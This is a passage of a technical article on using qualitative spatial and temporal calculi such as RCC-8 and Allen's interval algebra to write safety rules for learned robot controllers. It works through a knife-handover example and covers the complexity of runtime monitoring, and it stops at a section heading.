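# Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi as Safety Specification Languages for Learned Robot Controllers

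## What are learned robot controllers, runtime monitors and qualitative calculi?

Qualitative spatial and temporal calculi are small formal languages for describing how things are arranged in space and time. They use a fixed set of relations, such as "overlaps", "inside" or "before", instead of coordinates, and have rules for deriving new relations from known ones. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied them since the 1980s for uses such as geographical databases and language understanding. A safety specification is a precise statement of what a robot must and must not do. People tend to phrase such requirements as everyday relations ("keep the blade out of this area", "stop before the person arrives"), so the calculi are a natural candidate for writing them. An explicit specification is most needed when a neural network controls the robot, because no programmer has written the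 safety rules into the code.

### Learned controllers

A learned controller, or policy, is a neural network that maps sensor readings, and sometimes a language instruction, to robot actions. The smallest have a few layers, take in joint angles and velocities, and output motor commands. Engineers often train them by reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, usually in simulation first, and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

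At the large end stand vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the red block". Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write such a policy as a probability distribution over actions,

π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l)

where a_t is the action at time t, o_≤t is everything the robot has observed so far (images and, on some robots, joint readings), l is the instruction and θ stands for the weights. A visual encoder turns the images into vectors, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into motion. Some decoders put out a whole chunk of future actions from one observation. That makes the motion smoother, and it also means that the robot replans less often. OpenVLA, an open-source model of this type, has 7 billion weights, and Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular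 Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, give 5 billion for the backbone of a more recent one, π0.6.

Most VLA models learn by imitation. People steer robots through tasks, and training raises the probability that the network assigns to whatever the demonstrator did next. This objective has no explicit term for keeping knives away from hands. If the demonstrators kept blades away from people, the network may have learned to do the same, but it may just as well have learned another habit that coincided with it in the recordings, such as keeping the blade to the left of the chopping board. Both habits produce the same actions on the training data, but they can produce different actions when someone stands on the left. An engineer can't check which habit the network learned by reading its weights, because they are several billion numbers with no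 explicit rule among them.

Reinforcement learning does not remove the difficulty. A designer can subtract reward for every contact with a person, but a policy that maximises total reward may still make contact if it gains more reward than it loses. Kim and colleagues add that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, so there is least data on the most harmful mistakes. They argue that safety that exists only inside the model sets no run-time limit that the model cannot bypass. Their argument rests on how the systems work and not on experiments on the weights, but it is reason enough to check the robot's behaviour from outside the model.

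### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

Verification before deployment is the most ambitious kind of check. Engineers build a mathematical model of the robot, its controller and its surroundings, then try to prove that no possible run breaks the specification. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) judge in *RTAMT*, which describes a monitoring tool, that the available techniques do not scale to modern robots, so such proofs require very large resources where they are possible at all.

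A runtime monitor is a program that reads a system's behaviour as it happens and reports whether a specification holds. It checks only the run in progress, not all possible runs. Its output, called the verdict, is "satisfied", "violated" or "not yet known". The monitor needs data on where the relevant things are, but not the policy's weights, so the policy can remain a black box. The drawback is that a monitor reports a violation only after it has happened.

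Enforcement means intervening rather than only reporting. For instance, a shield replaces the controller's action when that action would lead to a violation. Yamaguchi and colleagues use "runtime assurance" to mean a detector combined with a safe fallback, where the monitor is the detector.

All of this has to happen quickly. Li and colleagues point out that when a situation unfolds within milliseconds, a safety check can make the right decision too late to be useful.

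### A knife, a hand and a zone

Kim and colleagues use handing over a knife as one case to show the limits of ordinary collision filters, which enforce physical constraints but cannot infer that a particular object is dangerous in a particular situation. In a simple version of this case, an arm under a learned policy holds a knife near a person. Region G is the space that the gripped knife fills, and region H is the space that the person's hand fills. A protective zone, Z, moves with the hand and always contains it with some room to spare. Once an engineer has chosen the size of Z in centimetres, the remaining question no longer involves centimetres, only how the three regions relate.

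### Base relations and RCC-8

Every qualitative calculus starts from a finite set of base relations, exactly one of which holds between any two objects. Dylla, Lee and colleagues (2015) show why this requirement matters in *A Survey of Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi*, using points on a line with the relations <, = and >. Without =, no relation would hold between two simultaneous events, so the standard reasoning procedure would wrongly declare that situation impossible. If the relations were ≤ and ≥ instead, both would hold between the two events, giving the same situation two descriptions.

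RCC-8, the best-known spatial calculus, has eight base relations between regions. *Efficient Methods for Qualitative Spatial Reasoning* (Renz and Nebel, 2011) bases the calculus on the single notion of connection. Two regions are connected if they share at least one point, counting their boundaries. A region can consist of separate pieces.

| Symbol | Name | What it means for regions x and y |
|---|---|---|
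| DC | disconnected | x and y share no point, not even on their boundaries |
| EC | externally connected | x and y touch, but their interiors do not overlap |
| PO | partially overlapping | the interiors overlap, and neither region contains the other |
| TPP | tangential proper part | x lies inside y and touches y's boundary |
| NTPP | non-tangential proper part | x lies inside y, clear of y's boundary |
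| TPPi | converse of TPP | y lies inside x and touches x's boundary |
| NTPPi | converse of NTPP | y lies inside x, clear of x's boundary |
| EQ | equal | x and y are the same region |

In the kitchen scene, H NTPP Z holds by construction, and G DC Z holds as long as the arm works correctly. If the knife drifts towards the hand, its relation to the zone changes in a fixed order. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026), a benchmark that tests language models on these calculi, describes two relations as conceptual neighbours when one can directly follow the other under continuous movement or change of shape. DC and PO are not neighbours, because a blade has to touch the edge of the zone before it can reach in, though a camera may well miss that contact if it happens between two frames.

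The exact relation is often unknown, so a calculus also allows disjunctions, which are sets of base relations. For example, G {DC, EC} H means that the knife is either clear of the hand or just touching it. Eight base relations give 2⁸ = 256 such sets, from the empty set, which no pair of regions can satisfy, to the set of all eight, which carries no information. The same notation can express a permission. Read as a rule, G {DC, EC} H allows the knife to touch the hand but not to overlap it.

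### Converse, composition and constraint networks

The converse of a relation is the relation that holds when the two objects are listed in the opposite order. NTPPi is the converse of NTPP, so H NTPP Z and Z NTPPi H describe the same fact. DC, EC, PO and EQ are each their own converse.

Composition does most of the work in these calculi. Suppose x stands in relation r to y, and y stands in relation s to z. The composition of r and s collects every relation that could then hold between x and z:

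r ∘ s = {(x, z) : there is some y with x r y and y s z}

For RCC-8, the results fit in an eight-by-eight table. Suppose a sensor reports G DC Z, and H NTPP Z is known. The converse of the second fact is Z NTPPi H, and the table entry for DC ∘ NTPPi is DC alone, so G DC H. This holds because every point of the hand is in the zone, and the knife shares no point with the zone. A monitor can therefore conclude that the knife is clear of the hand without measuring the distance between them, as long as the hand really is inside the zone.

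The inference becomes much weaker once the blade crosses the edge of Z. From G PO Z and Z NTPPi H, the composition table gives {DC, EC, PO, TPPi, NTPPi}, so the blade may be clear of the hand, touching it or cutting into it. Composition excludes only the three relations in which the whole knife would lie within the hand or coincide with it, and these were not a practical concern. From this point on, the monitor must use direct observations of the hand.

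Dylla and colleagues allow a composition table to list too many possibilities but never too few. Extra entries make the table less informative, but a missing one could lead a monitor to rule out the arrangement actually in front of the robot.

A constraint network is a set of objects with the relations allowed between each pair. Renz and Nebel store it as a square matrix M in which the entry M_ij holds the allowed relations between region i and region j. The kitchen scene gives a network of three regions and three pairs. The consistency problem is the question whether any arrangement of objects satisfies every constraint in the network, and the usual first attack on it is to apply

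M_ij ← M_ij ∩ (M_ik ∘ M_kj)

to every triple of objects, again and again, until no entry shrinks any further. The result is the network's algebraic closure. Suppose that one sensor reports G DC Z, that H NTPP Z is known, and that a second sensor reports G PO H. Composition leaves only DC between knife and hand, the second sensor allows only PO, and the intersection is empty. No arrangement of three regions fits. Since the real knife, hand and zone are in some arrangement or other, at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

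If algebraic closure produces an empty entry, the network is inconsistent, but an inconsistent network does not always produce one. Dylla and colleagues give the example of x₀ < x₁ < x₂ < x₃, where each variable can only be 0, 1 or 2. The constraints need four different values and only three are available, yet algebraic closure produces no empty entry.

### Allen's interval algebra

Allen's interval algebra describes how stretches of time relate to each other, as RCC-8 does for regions. Allen (1983) introduced it in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* to record purely relative knowledge, such as that one event happened during another when nobody knows the date of either. Its thirteen base relations are the seven below and the converses of the first six.

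| Relation | Symbol | Converse | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| x before y | < | > | x ends before y starts |
| x meets y | m | mi | x ends at the moment y starts |
| x overlaps y | o | oi | x starts first, y starts before x ends, and x ends before y does |
| x starts y | s | si | they start together and x ends first |
| x during y | d | di | x starts after y and ends before y |
| x finishes y | f | fi | x starts after y and they end together |
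| x equals y | = | = | they start together and end together |

Counting the possible positions of x's two ends confirms the thirteen relations. Each end can fall in one of five places relative to y: before it, at its start, inside it, at its end, or after it. If the ends fall in different places, there are ten possible arrangements, because x's start must come before its end. Both ends can also fall before y, inside it, or after it, which adds three.

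Disjunction, converse and composition work the same way for intervals. Allen writes "these two intervals have no time in common" as the set {<, >, m, mi}, which would serve as a rule that the knife may not be cutting while the person is reaching across the board. Allen also infers that if i is during j, and j is before k, then i is before k. In the kitchen, if a knife stroke happens during the chopping, and the chopping ends before the person reaches in, then the stroke ends before the reach begins.

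The algebra is limited for safety purposes because none of its thirteen relations includes a duration. "Before" covers a margin of a millisecond as well as an hour. The relations also compare whole intervals, but during a run a monitor has often observed only the beginning of one. If the person reaches in during the chopping, the monitor cannot yet determine whether the reach will end before the chopping does or outlast it.

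### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Temporal logics instead describe time with statements about sequences of moments. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) starts from atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each moment. One example is "The robot is at a safe distance from a human", whose truth depends on both the robot and the human. The most direct way to join the two traditions is to use relations from a qualitative calculus, such as G DC Z, as the atomic propositions in temporal logic formulas.

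In linear temporal logic (LTL), the basic operator for this is "until". The formula "p until q" holds at a given step if q holds at that step or a later one, and p holds at every step before then. "Eventually q" is short for "true until q", and "always p" is short for "not eventually not p". Because "until" requires its second condition to occur, "the knife stays outside the zone until the person gives a signal" is violated if the signal never comes, even if the robot keeps the knife outside forever. Tumova and colleagues give an example in which a robot should avoid an epoxy floor, and write the requirement as "not always epoxy". Under their definitions, a robot satisfies this formula by stepping off the floor once. The formula that requires it to stay off the floor is "always not epoxy".

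LTL specifies the order of events but not their timing. It can require that the knife eventually leave the zone, but it can't set a deadline. Metric temporal logic (MTL) keeps LTL's true-or-false propositions and adds time intervals to the operators, so it can express "eventually within 2 seconds". Signal temporal logic (STL) also has time intervals, but it replaces the propositions with numerical thresholds on continuous signals, such as "the distance from knife to hand is at least 10 centimetres".

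Thresholds let a monitor report a margin along with its verdict. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this margin robustness and illustrate it with two runs of a controller whose output must always stay at or below 1.1. One run satisfies the rule with a robustness of +0.048, which means its output came no closer than 0.048 to the limit. The other violates the rule with a robustness of −0.198, which means its output exceeded the limit by up to 0.198. RCC-8 provides no such margin, because it assigns the same relation, DC, to a knife one millimetre outside the zone and a knife across the room.

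### Two rules for the scene

The first rule for the kitchen constrains space alone, and the same condition applies at every moment:

always (G DC H)

A monitor checking the rule "the knife never touches the hand" can report a violation as soon as it detects contact. The monitor cannot report "satisfied" while the robot is still running, because contact could still occur.

The second rule has a time bound. It tolerates a brief intrusion into the zone and demands a prompt exit:

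always (if not G DC Z, then eventually within 2 seconds G DC Z)

When the blade touches or enters the zone, the verdict on that intrusion is "not yet known" until the knife is out or the two seconds are up. Yamaguchi and colleagues handle rules of this kind by postponing evaluation until the time window has closed, when the monitor has all the data it needs. The rule also allows any number of brief intrusions, so a knife that enters the zone every second and leaves immediately never violates it.

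The composition worked out above lets the monitor infer that the first rule holds while the knife is clear of the zone, whether or not a camera can see the hand. The monitor can't make that inference during an intrusion, when the second rule's clock is running.

### The central question

The theory of these calculi is mostly about the consistency problem. The problem is NP-complete for the full set of 256 RCC-8 relations, so Renz and Nebel consider it unlikely that any algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of regions. Such algorithms do exist for certain subsets of the relations, which are called tractable. Do these results help a monitor that must decide many times a second?

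These results concern whether any arrangement could satisfy a network of possibly very many regions. The kitchen monitor has only three regions and observes an actual arrangement, so it is not obvious that the results matter there. If its sensors report the relation between knife and hand directly, the monitor can check the first rule at that moment with a single comparison and no reasoning. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the hand, the monitor has to reason from the relations it can still observe, and then it matters how long that reasoning takes and whether the procedure can miss a contradiction.

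## What do the decidability and tractability results establish?

The consistency problem sets no limits on the size or shape of the regions that may satisfy a network. If a network is inconsistent, no combination of knife, hand and zone that the robot could encounter will satisfy it. Showing that a network is consistent establishes much less, because the regions that satisfy it may look nothing like a knife or a hand.

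### Algebraic closure on four regions

One more region in the kitchen scene is enough to show the standard procedure at work. Let W be the work area above the chopping board. An engineer writes down three constraints:

- G NTPP W: the gripped knife stays inside the work area, clear of its edge.
- W {DC, EC} Z: the work area does not overlap the protective zone.
- H NTPP Z: the hand is inside the zone.

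Four regions form six pairs. The engineer has specified only three, so the entries for the other three start as the full set of eight base relations. Algebraic closure fills them in as follows.

| Step | Regions compared | Composition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G, W, Z | NTPP ∘ {DC, EC} = {DC} | G DC Z |
| 2 | G, Z, H | DC ∘ NTPPi = {DC} | G DC H |
| 3 | W, Z, H | {DC, EC} ∘ NTPPi = {DC} | W DC H |

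The remaining triples remove nothing further, so the procedure stops. The three constraints imply that the knife must stay clear of the hand, although the engineer never wrote this.

Suppose the task also requires the person to reach over part of the board, which adds H PO W. Step 3 leaves only DC for that pair, but the new constraint allows only PO, so the entry becomes empty and the four requirements cannot all hold. Shrinking the zone or using a board of another shape would not help, because the contradiction does not depend on size or shape.

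Renz and Nebel, who call the procedure path-consistency, keep the triples that still need checking in a queue. Whenever an entry shrinks, their algorithm puts back every triple that contains the changed pair. An entry starts with at most eight base relations and loses at least one at each change, so it can change at most eight times. With n regions there are about n²/2 entries, and each change puts back about 2n triples, so the total work is at most proportional to n³. Four regions need 12 checks in the first pass, ten need 360 and a hundred need 485,100. Renz and Nebel store the composition of every pair of the 256 relations in a table of about 128 kilobytes, so each composition takes a single lookup. Their program ran about ten times faster when it took the most restrictive relations from the queue first.

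### Why the full problem is NP-complete

In RCC-8, algebraic closure can fail to detect an inconsistency in a network of just five regions arranged in a ring. Suppose each region either lies inside its neighbour or contains it, which is the relation {NTPP, NTPPi}, and regions that are not neighbours partially overlap. If A were inside B and B inside C, then A would be inside C, but A and C must only partially overlap. So each region must either contain both its neighbours or lie inside both, and these two roles must alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of regions. Closure removes nothing because it compares three regions at a time, and any three of these five can satisfy the constraints between them.

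A program that has to get such cases right must search. It picks a pair with several possible relations, tries one, runs closure again, and backtracks if that leads to a contradiction. Once every pair has a single base relation, closure gives the correct answer. The problem is therefore in NP, because closure can check a guess of one base relation per pair in cubic time.

The difficulty comes from either-or relations such as {NTPP, NTPPi}. Each allows two alternatives, and constraints with other regions can make the choice for one pair of regions depend on the choice for another, so a network of constraints can encode a logic puzzle. Renz and Nebel list 76 RCC-8 relations, including this one, that each make the problem NP-complete when a specification uses it alongside the eight base relations.

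Allen's interval algebra is hard for a similar reason. Suppose a kitchen has a list of jobs, where some pairs must overlap in time, some must not, and the rest are free. Deciding whether a timetable exists is the interval graph sandwich problem, which *Towards Single Exponential Time for Temporal and Spatial Reasoning* (Lagerkvist, Groven and Eriksson, 2026) uses as its example of an NP-hard fragment of the algebra. The switch here is the relation "one job before the other, in either order".

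### Tractable subsets

Exactly three maximal tractable subsets of RCC-8 contain all eight base relations: Ĥ₈ with 148 relations, C₈ with 158 and Q₈ with 160. Maximal means that adding any further relation makes the consistency problem NP-complete. Algebraic closure alone decides consistency within each subset, so a specification whose relations all belong to one of these subsets needs no search. The following results come from checking some likely safety relations against Renz and Nebel's definitions.

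| Relation | Possible use | Ĥ₈ | C₈ | Q₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {DC, EC} | the knife may touch the hand but not overlap it | yes | yes | yes |
| {TPP, NTPP, EQ} | the tool stays within its area | yes | yes | no |
| {DC, EC, TPP, NTPP} | each tool is wholly in the tray or wholly out of it | yes | no | yes |
| {NTPP, NTPPi} | one of the two is inside the other | no | no | no |

The smallest subset is the most useful one here because keep-out and stay-inside rules all lie in Ĥ₈. It is hard to think of a safety rule that needs the last row.

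The tractability results are less favorable for temporal relations. Allen's algebra has 2¹³ = 8,192 relations, and Bernhard Nebel and Hans-Jürgen Bürckert showed in 1995 that the ORD-Horn subset, with 868 relations, is the only maximal tractable subset that contains all thirteen base relations. To belong to it, a relation must be expressible as a set of clauses about the intervals' endpoints, each a disjunction in which at most one part has the form "a ≤ b" or "a = b" and all the others have the form "a ≠ b". "During" meets this condition, but the rule that the knife may not cut while the person reaches across the board does not. That rule requires either that the cutting end by the time the reach starts or that the reach end by the time the cutting starts, and both parts have the form "a ≤ b". So mutual exclusion, probably the most natural safety rule about time, lies outside the ORD-Horn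 subset.

### How hard are typical networks?

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Renz and Nebel tested how often slow cases occur by generating random networks and varying the average number of constraints on each region. As that number rose, the networks changed abruptly from nearly all consistent to nearly all inconsistent, a pattern that researchers call a phase transition. For networks that drew on all the relations, the change came at about 8 to 10 constraints per region, and almost all the slow cases occurred in that range.

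Even so, slow cases were rare. Renz and Nebel compared 20 search strategies on 759,000 such networks of 10 to 100 regions. At least one strategy visited more than 10,000 nodes of the search tree on only 788 networks, and on all but one of these, another strategy finished within that limit. Networks that passed closure were consistent, except for a few near the phase transition. On larger networks, they ran four strategies in turn. With 500 regions, 99% of the networks in the phase-transition range took at most about 90 seconds on a workstation from around 2001.

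However, when Renz and Nebel built networks only from the 76 hard relations, almost every 80-region network in the phase-transition range was slow to solve. Most networks in that range also passed closure, but few were consistent, so a program that relied on closure alone would usually have been wrong.

The experiments use random networks, whereas in a robot's workspace an engineer knows most of the relations and the rest follow from a few rules. If those rules use only relations in Ĥ₈, no search is needed and the phase transition doesn't matter. The experiments are more relevant to someone who wants to use the whole calculus, for whom the results are mostly reassuring.

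### Faster exact algorithms

The best earlier worst-case bound for RCC-8 was about (0.531n)ⁿ steps for n regions. It came from listing the orders in which the regions could contain one another, since each order leaves a problem that closure-like methods can solve quickly. Lagerkvist and colleagues lowered the bound to (cn/log n)ⁿ for some constant c. Their algorithm builds the orders from smaller sets of regions and discards a partial order if another one leaves fewer conflicts for the regions not yet added. It needs up to (cn/log n)^(n/2) units of memory.

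The timetable problem has a faster algorithm, which takes about 4ⁿ steps for n intervals. It places the 2n endpoints from left to right and stores only one ordering for each set of endpoints placed so far. One ordering is enough because intervals that have already ended have fixed relations to all the others, and intervals that are still open overlap each other whatever order they started in. For ten intervals, there are about a million sets, while a full enumeration would have to check 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, orderings.

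Lagerkvist and colleagues also show why clever branching over the constraints is unlikely to reach such a bound. If n regions must be pairwise disconnected, none of the n(n−1)/2 constraints is redundant, because dropping any one would allow two regions to coincide. Branching therefore has to handle a number of constraints that grows with the square of n.

Nobody knows yet whether RCC-8 has an algorithm whose running time is a fixed number to the power n. The question has little practical bearing on robots, because the new bound describes growth for very large n and leaves the constant c unspecified, and Lagerkvist and colleagues report no running times.

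### Where algebraic closure fails on base relations

In RCC-8 and Allen's algebra, closure decides consistency once every entry is a single base relation. Calculi of direction and relative position often lack this property. A robot could use the relations "left of", "right of" and "on", between a point and the line through two other points, for rules such as "pass the person on the left". Since each relation involves three objects, five permutations replace the converse, and Dylla and colleagues add that there is no longer a single natural choice of composition.

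A deeper obstacle is that closure can miss contradictions that follow from plane geometry. If points A, B and C lie in order on one line and D, E and F lie in order on another, then by Pappus's theorem the three points where AE crosses BD, AF crosses CD, and BF crosses CE lie on a straight line. A full list of the left, right and on relations among these nine points therefore cannot be satisfied if it places the third crossing slightly to the left of the line through the other two. But any four of the points can satisfy the relations listed among them, so a closure procedure that compares four points at a time removes nothing. Searching through disjunctions doesn't help either, because the list contains none. Calculi for oriented points or directed line segments have the same problem if they can express these three relations.

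*Temporal Sequences of Qualitative Information* (Cohen-Solal, Bouzid and Niveau, 2017) points out that even where closure detects every inconsistency among Allen relations alone, it can miss one when a specification also compares durations. Suppose one job consists of phase a followed directly by phase b, and another of phase c followed directly by phase d. Phases a and c are equally long, and so are b and d, yet the first job is specified to be longer than the second. The constraints on any three of these six intervals can be satisfied together, but the constraints on all six cannot. Closure misses this because it compares lengths without adding them.

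### Regions and bodies

A correct proof that an RCC-8 network is consistent shows that some set of regions satisfies its constraints, but not that the physical objects a robot handles can satisfy them. For example, a network in which a hundred knives lie inside one drawer without overlapping is consistent even if the real drawer is too small to hold them, because RCC-8 does not represent size.

Whether a set of constraints can be satisfied also depends on the shapes the regions may take. Suppose the constraints require, for every way of dividing five small objects into two groups, two bodies that do not touch, with one group inside each. Regions made of separate pieces can meet this requirement. Convex bodies, which have no dents or holes, cannot, because by Radon's theorem any five points in space can be divided into two groups such that every convex body containing one group meets every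 convex body containing the other.

Rigidity also creates conflicts between time periods. Cohen-Solal and colleagues describe three boxes over three periods. In the first, the blue box is in the red one. In the second, the red box is in the green one, and either the blue box is in the red one or the red box is in the blue one. In the third, the green box is in the blue one. Each period is possible on its own, and boxes that can stretch could go through all three. Boxes of constant size could not, because the first two periods require blue to be smaller than red and red to be smaller than green, so green cannot fit in blue.

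An inconsistency proof applies to the robot because real bodies are among the regions the proof covers. If the four kitchen requirements contradict each other, no hardware will satisfy them. A consistency proof applies to the robot only with a separate geometric check of sizes and shapes.

### Adding temporal logic

Rules such as "always (G DC H)" apply RCC-8 relations at many moments. Wolter and Zakharyaschev (2000), in *Spatio-temporal representation and reasoning based on RCC-8*, arranged the ways of joining the calculus to linear temporal logic in a hierarchy. In its lowest level, ST0, temporal operators apply only to statements about regions. ST1 also allows "next" on a region, so that "next H" is the space that the hand will fill one step later. ST2 allows the other operators on regions as well, and "eventually H" is then all the space that the hand will fill at any later time, taken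 together. A plus sign marks the Boolean extension of a level, in which formulas can also form unions, intersections and complements of regions. (Later papers shift the labels a little.)

*Combining Spatial and Temporal Logics* (Gabelaia, Kontchakov and colleagues, 2005) determined how hard it is to decide whether a formula in such a language is satisfiable, meaning that some run with some regions makes it true. PSPACE-complete problems need memory that grows polynomially with the size of the formula, though the known algorithms can take exponential time. EXPSPACE-complete problems can need exponential memory. In the examples, T is a tool tray, C is the robot's enclosure, and "in" abbreviates {TPP, NTPP, EQ}.

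| Language | Example | Meaning | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST0 | always (if G DC Z, then next (G {DC, EC} Z)) | a knife clear of the zone can at most touch it one step later | PSPACE-complete |
| ST0⁺ | always (G in W ∪ T) | the knife stays within the work area and tray combined | PSPACE-complete |
| ST1 | always (G {DC, EC} next H) | the knife does not overlap the space that the hand is about to fill | PSPACE-complete |
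| ST1⁺ | always (next G in G ∪ W) | the knife enters no new space outside the work area | EXPSPACE-complete |
| ST2 | G DC eventually H | the knife is clear of everywhere the hand will later be | for finite runs, between PSPACE and EXPSPACE |
| ST2⁺ | (eventually G ∪ eventually H) in C | all later positions of knife and hand lie in the enclosure | for finite runs, EXPSPACE-complete |

Gabelaia and colleagues left open whether the two ST2 languages are decidable over infinite runs, except when each region has only finitely many possible states.

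Linear temporal logic is already PSPACE-complete, so ST0 does not increase the worst-case complexity. The proof is simple enough to serve as an algorithm that replaces each spatial statement with a new Boolean variable, solves the temporal formula, then checks whether the spatial statements chosen for each step are consistent. Each step can be checked separately because the language cannot compare a region at one step with the same region at another.

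In ST1 the steps do interact, and Gabelaia and colleagues call their PSPACE result for it unexpected. The result depends on being able to complete a partial arrangement of regions. Philippe Balbiani and Jean-François Condotta had generalized this idea in 2002, proving that linear temporal logic over a qualitative calculus is PSPACE-complete whenever partial arrangements can always be completed. This means that in a consistent network of base relations, any placement of some objects that respects the constraints among them extends to a placement of all the objects. Points on the rational number line have this property because there is always room between two different points, but points restricted to whole numbers do not, since x = 1 and y = 2 leave no room for a z between them. Gabelaia and colleagues adapted the idea to RCC-8 by using a suitable class of spatial models.

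Unions and complements make satisfiability much harder to decide because they let a formula constrain every point of space at once, for example by requiring that each point lie in region P either now or at the next step. Each point then has its own history, and a decision procedure has to keep track of very many of these together. Even constraints of the form "X equals the union of Y and Z" are enough to make ST1 EXPSPACE-hard. If formulas may also combine regions and their interiors freely, the problem becomes 2EXPSPACE-complete, a further exponential increase. The spatial logic S4ᵤ, which can describe arbitrary sets of points, including boundaries with no interior, is only PSPACE-complete by itself, but applying "next" to its sets makes satisfiability undecidable, even for finite runs. Gabelaia and colleagues prove this by encoding Post's correspondence problem, a string-matching puzzle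 known to be undecidable.

For the kitchen, the important distinction is between ST1 and ST1⁺. ST1 lets an engineer describe the space that the hand will fill next while staying in PSPACE, where good solvers for RCC-8 and for temporal logic should suffice. ST1⁺ also allows regions to be combined inside such formulas, but loses the PSPACE guarantee. Gabelaia and colleagues caution that worst-case complexity is of little direct use in predicting how programs perform in practice, and note that provers exist for a logic into which ST1⁺ translates. All these results concern whether a formula could ever hold. Checking a formula against one observed run is a different and much easier task.

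### Continuity

Nothing in these logics stops a knife from being across the room at one step and inside the hand at the next. An engineer who wants physical motion has to add continuity constraints, which let a relation persist or change only to one of its conceptual neighbours. Cohen-Solal (2020), in *Tractable Fragments of Temporal Sequences of Topological Information*, uses this list, where the rows for TPPi and NTPPi mirror those for TPP and NTPP:

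| Relation now | Possible next relation, with no other in between |
|---|---|
| DC | DC, EC |
| EC | DC, EC, PO |
| PO | EC, PO, TPP, TPPi, EQ |
| TPP | PO, TPP, NTPP, EQ |
| NTPP | TPP, NTPP, EQ |
| EQ | PO, TPP, NTPP, TPPi, NTPPi, EQ |

The list depends on what counts as continuous change. Under the Hausdorff distance, the most common measure of distance between regions, some continuous changes violate the list. Cohen-Solal therefore uses a modified measure.

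For bodies of constant size the list is shorter, since a region that lies strictly inside another cannot become equal to it. The shorter list still permits the sequence TPP, PO, TPPi, which is impossible because x would have to be smaller than y at the start and larger at the end. Cohen-Solal and colleagues solve this by adding, for each pair of regions, a relation between their sizes that holds for the whole sequence. They assume that any continuous motion may occur between two observations. Under that assumption, closure decides consistency if the spatial constraints at all instants come from the same one of Ĥ₈, C₈ or Q₈. The work grows as mn³ + m²n² for m instants and n regions, whereas an older approach, which makes a separate copy of each region for each instant, grows as m³n³. With 20 regions and 10 instants that is 120,000 against 8 million, up to constant factors.

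This is the tractable case closest to a robot with a camera, because a knife can pass through several relations between two frames. However, the regions must keep a constant size but need not be rigid. In their proof, Cohen-Solal and colleagues build each region from many separate balls that move independently, keeping only the total volume fixed. A sequence that passes the check may therefore be impossible for a rigid object such as a knife.

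Cohen-Solal shows that closure no longer decides consistency for sequences of four or more instants if the sequence must record every change, so that a pair of regions passes directly from each listed relation to the next. This holds even if each entry is either a single base relation or completely unknown. In his six-region counterexample, x is inside y at the start and y is inside x at the end, so the two must be equal at the second or third instant. The other regions rule out equality at both instants, but closure does not combine these facts and so does not detect the inconsistency.

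He restores the guarantee in two ways. The first describes what holds throughout the intervals between instants as well as at each instant, which gives large tractable fragments. The second gives up, at some instants, the relations that contain NTPP without TPP. At those instants the engineer can no longer write that the hand is inside the zone without touching its boundary, only H {TPP, NTPP} Z. If the knife is clear of the zone, composition still proves that it is clear of the hand. If the knife touches the zone, the original constraint would have proved G DC H, but the weaker one proves only G {DC, EC} H, so the knife may be touching the hand.

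## How hard is it to check a running robot against such a specification?

The difficulty depends on the kind of check. Trace checking decides whether a recorded run satisfies the specification. It requires only the truth of each relation at each step, so the tractability results for RCC-8 and Allen's algebra hardly matter. Early-verdict monitoring reports a violation as soon as no continuation of the run can avoid it, even if the forbidden contact has not happened yet. The tractability results do matter here, because the monitor must determine whether some continuation could still satisfy the specification, which is a satisfiability problem.

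### Checking a recorded trace

If perception supplies the relation between every pair of regions at every step, a program can store a set of RCC-8 relations in eight bits, one per base relation, and test whether the relation between the knife and the hand is in {DC, EC} with one bitwise operation. The test takes the same time for a set in Ĥ₈ as for one of the 76 relations that make the consistency problem hard, because the program only checks whether the observed relation belongs to the set. A specification that constrains all 45 pairs among ten regions requires 45 tests per step.

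Temporal operators add little computation. The program can go backwards through the stored trace, working out each subformula's value at a step from values at that step and the next. For example, "always p" holds at a step if p holds there and "always p" holds at the next step. The total work grows with the length of the trace times the size of the formula.

In *Allen Linear (Interval) Temporal Logic*, Roşu and Bensalem point out that doing this while the system runs means repeating the walk through the trace whenever a new event arrives, and the trace keeps getting longer. A robot that makes 30 observations a second produces 108,000 steps in an hour. Roşu and Bensalem therefore assume that the monitor does not store past events, and they argue that an algorithm whose complexity is exponential in the size of the formula but independent of the length of the trace can be more practical.

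### Three verdicts

An early-verdict monitor returns "satisfied" if every continuation of the run satisfies the rule, "violated" if none does, and "not yet known" otherwise. A rule's form determines which of the first two verdicts it can ever receive. In the table, T is the tool tray.

| Rule | Can become "satisfied" | Can become "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| eventually (G in T) | yes | no |
| always (G DC H) | no | yes |
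| always (if not G DC Z, then eventually G DC Z) | no | no |
| always (if not G DC Z, then within 5 steps G DC Z) | no | yes |

The rule without a deadline is useless to this kind of monitor. However long the knife stays in the zone, it might leave at the next step, so the verdict never changes. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) uses four verdicts for runs that eventually end, splitting "not yet known" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated" according to whether the rule would hold if the run stopped now. The monitor can then at least report "currently violated" while the knife is in the zone.

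Spatial reasoning becomes necessary when several rules interact. Suppose that the robot must hand the knife over, and that the specification has three parts:

- always (H NTPP Z)
- always (if the stop button is pressed, then always G DC Z)
- eventually (G EC H)

Suppose someone presses the button before the handover. From then on, the knife must stay clear of the zone and the hand is inside it, so composition leaves DC (disconnected) as the only possible relation between knife and hand. The required touch can no longer happen, and the correct verdict is already "violated". A monitor that treats the relations as independent true-or-false propositions will output "not yet known" for as long as the robot runs.

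Roşu and Bensalem explain why early-verdict monitoring can be no easier than satisfiability. Before the first observation arrives, the monitor must report a violation if and only if the specification is unsatisfiable. The worst-case complexity of the spatio-temporal logics in the previous section therefore applies to this kind of monitoring too.

### Progression, step by step

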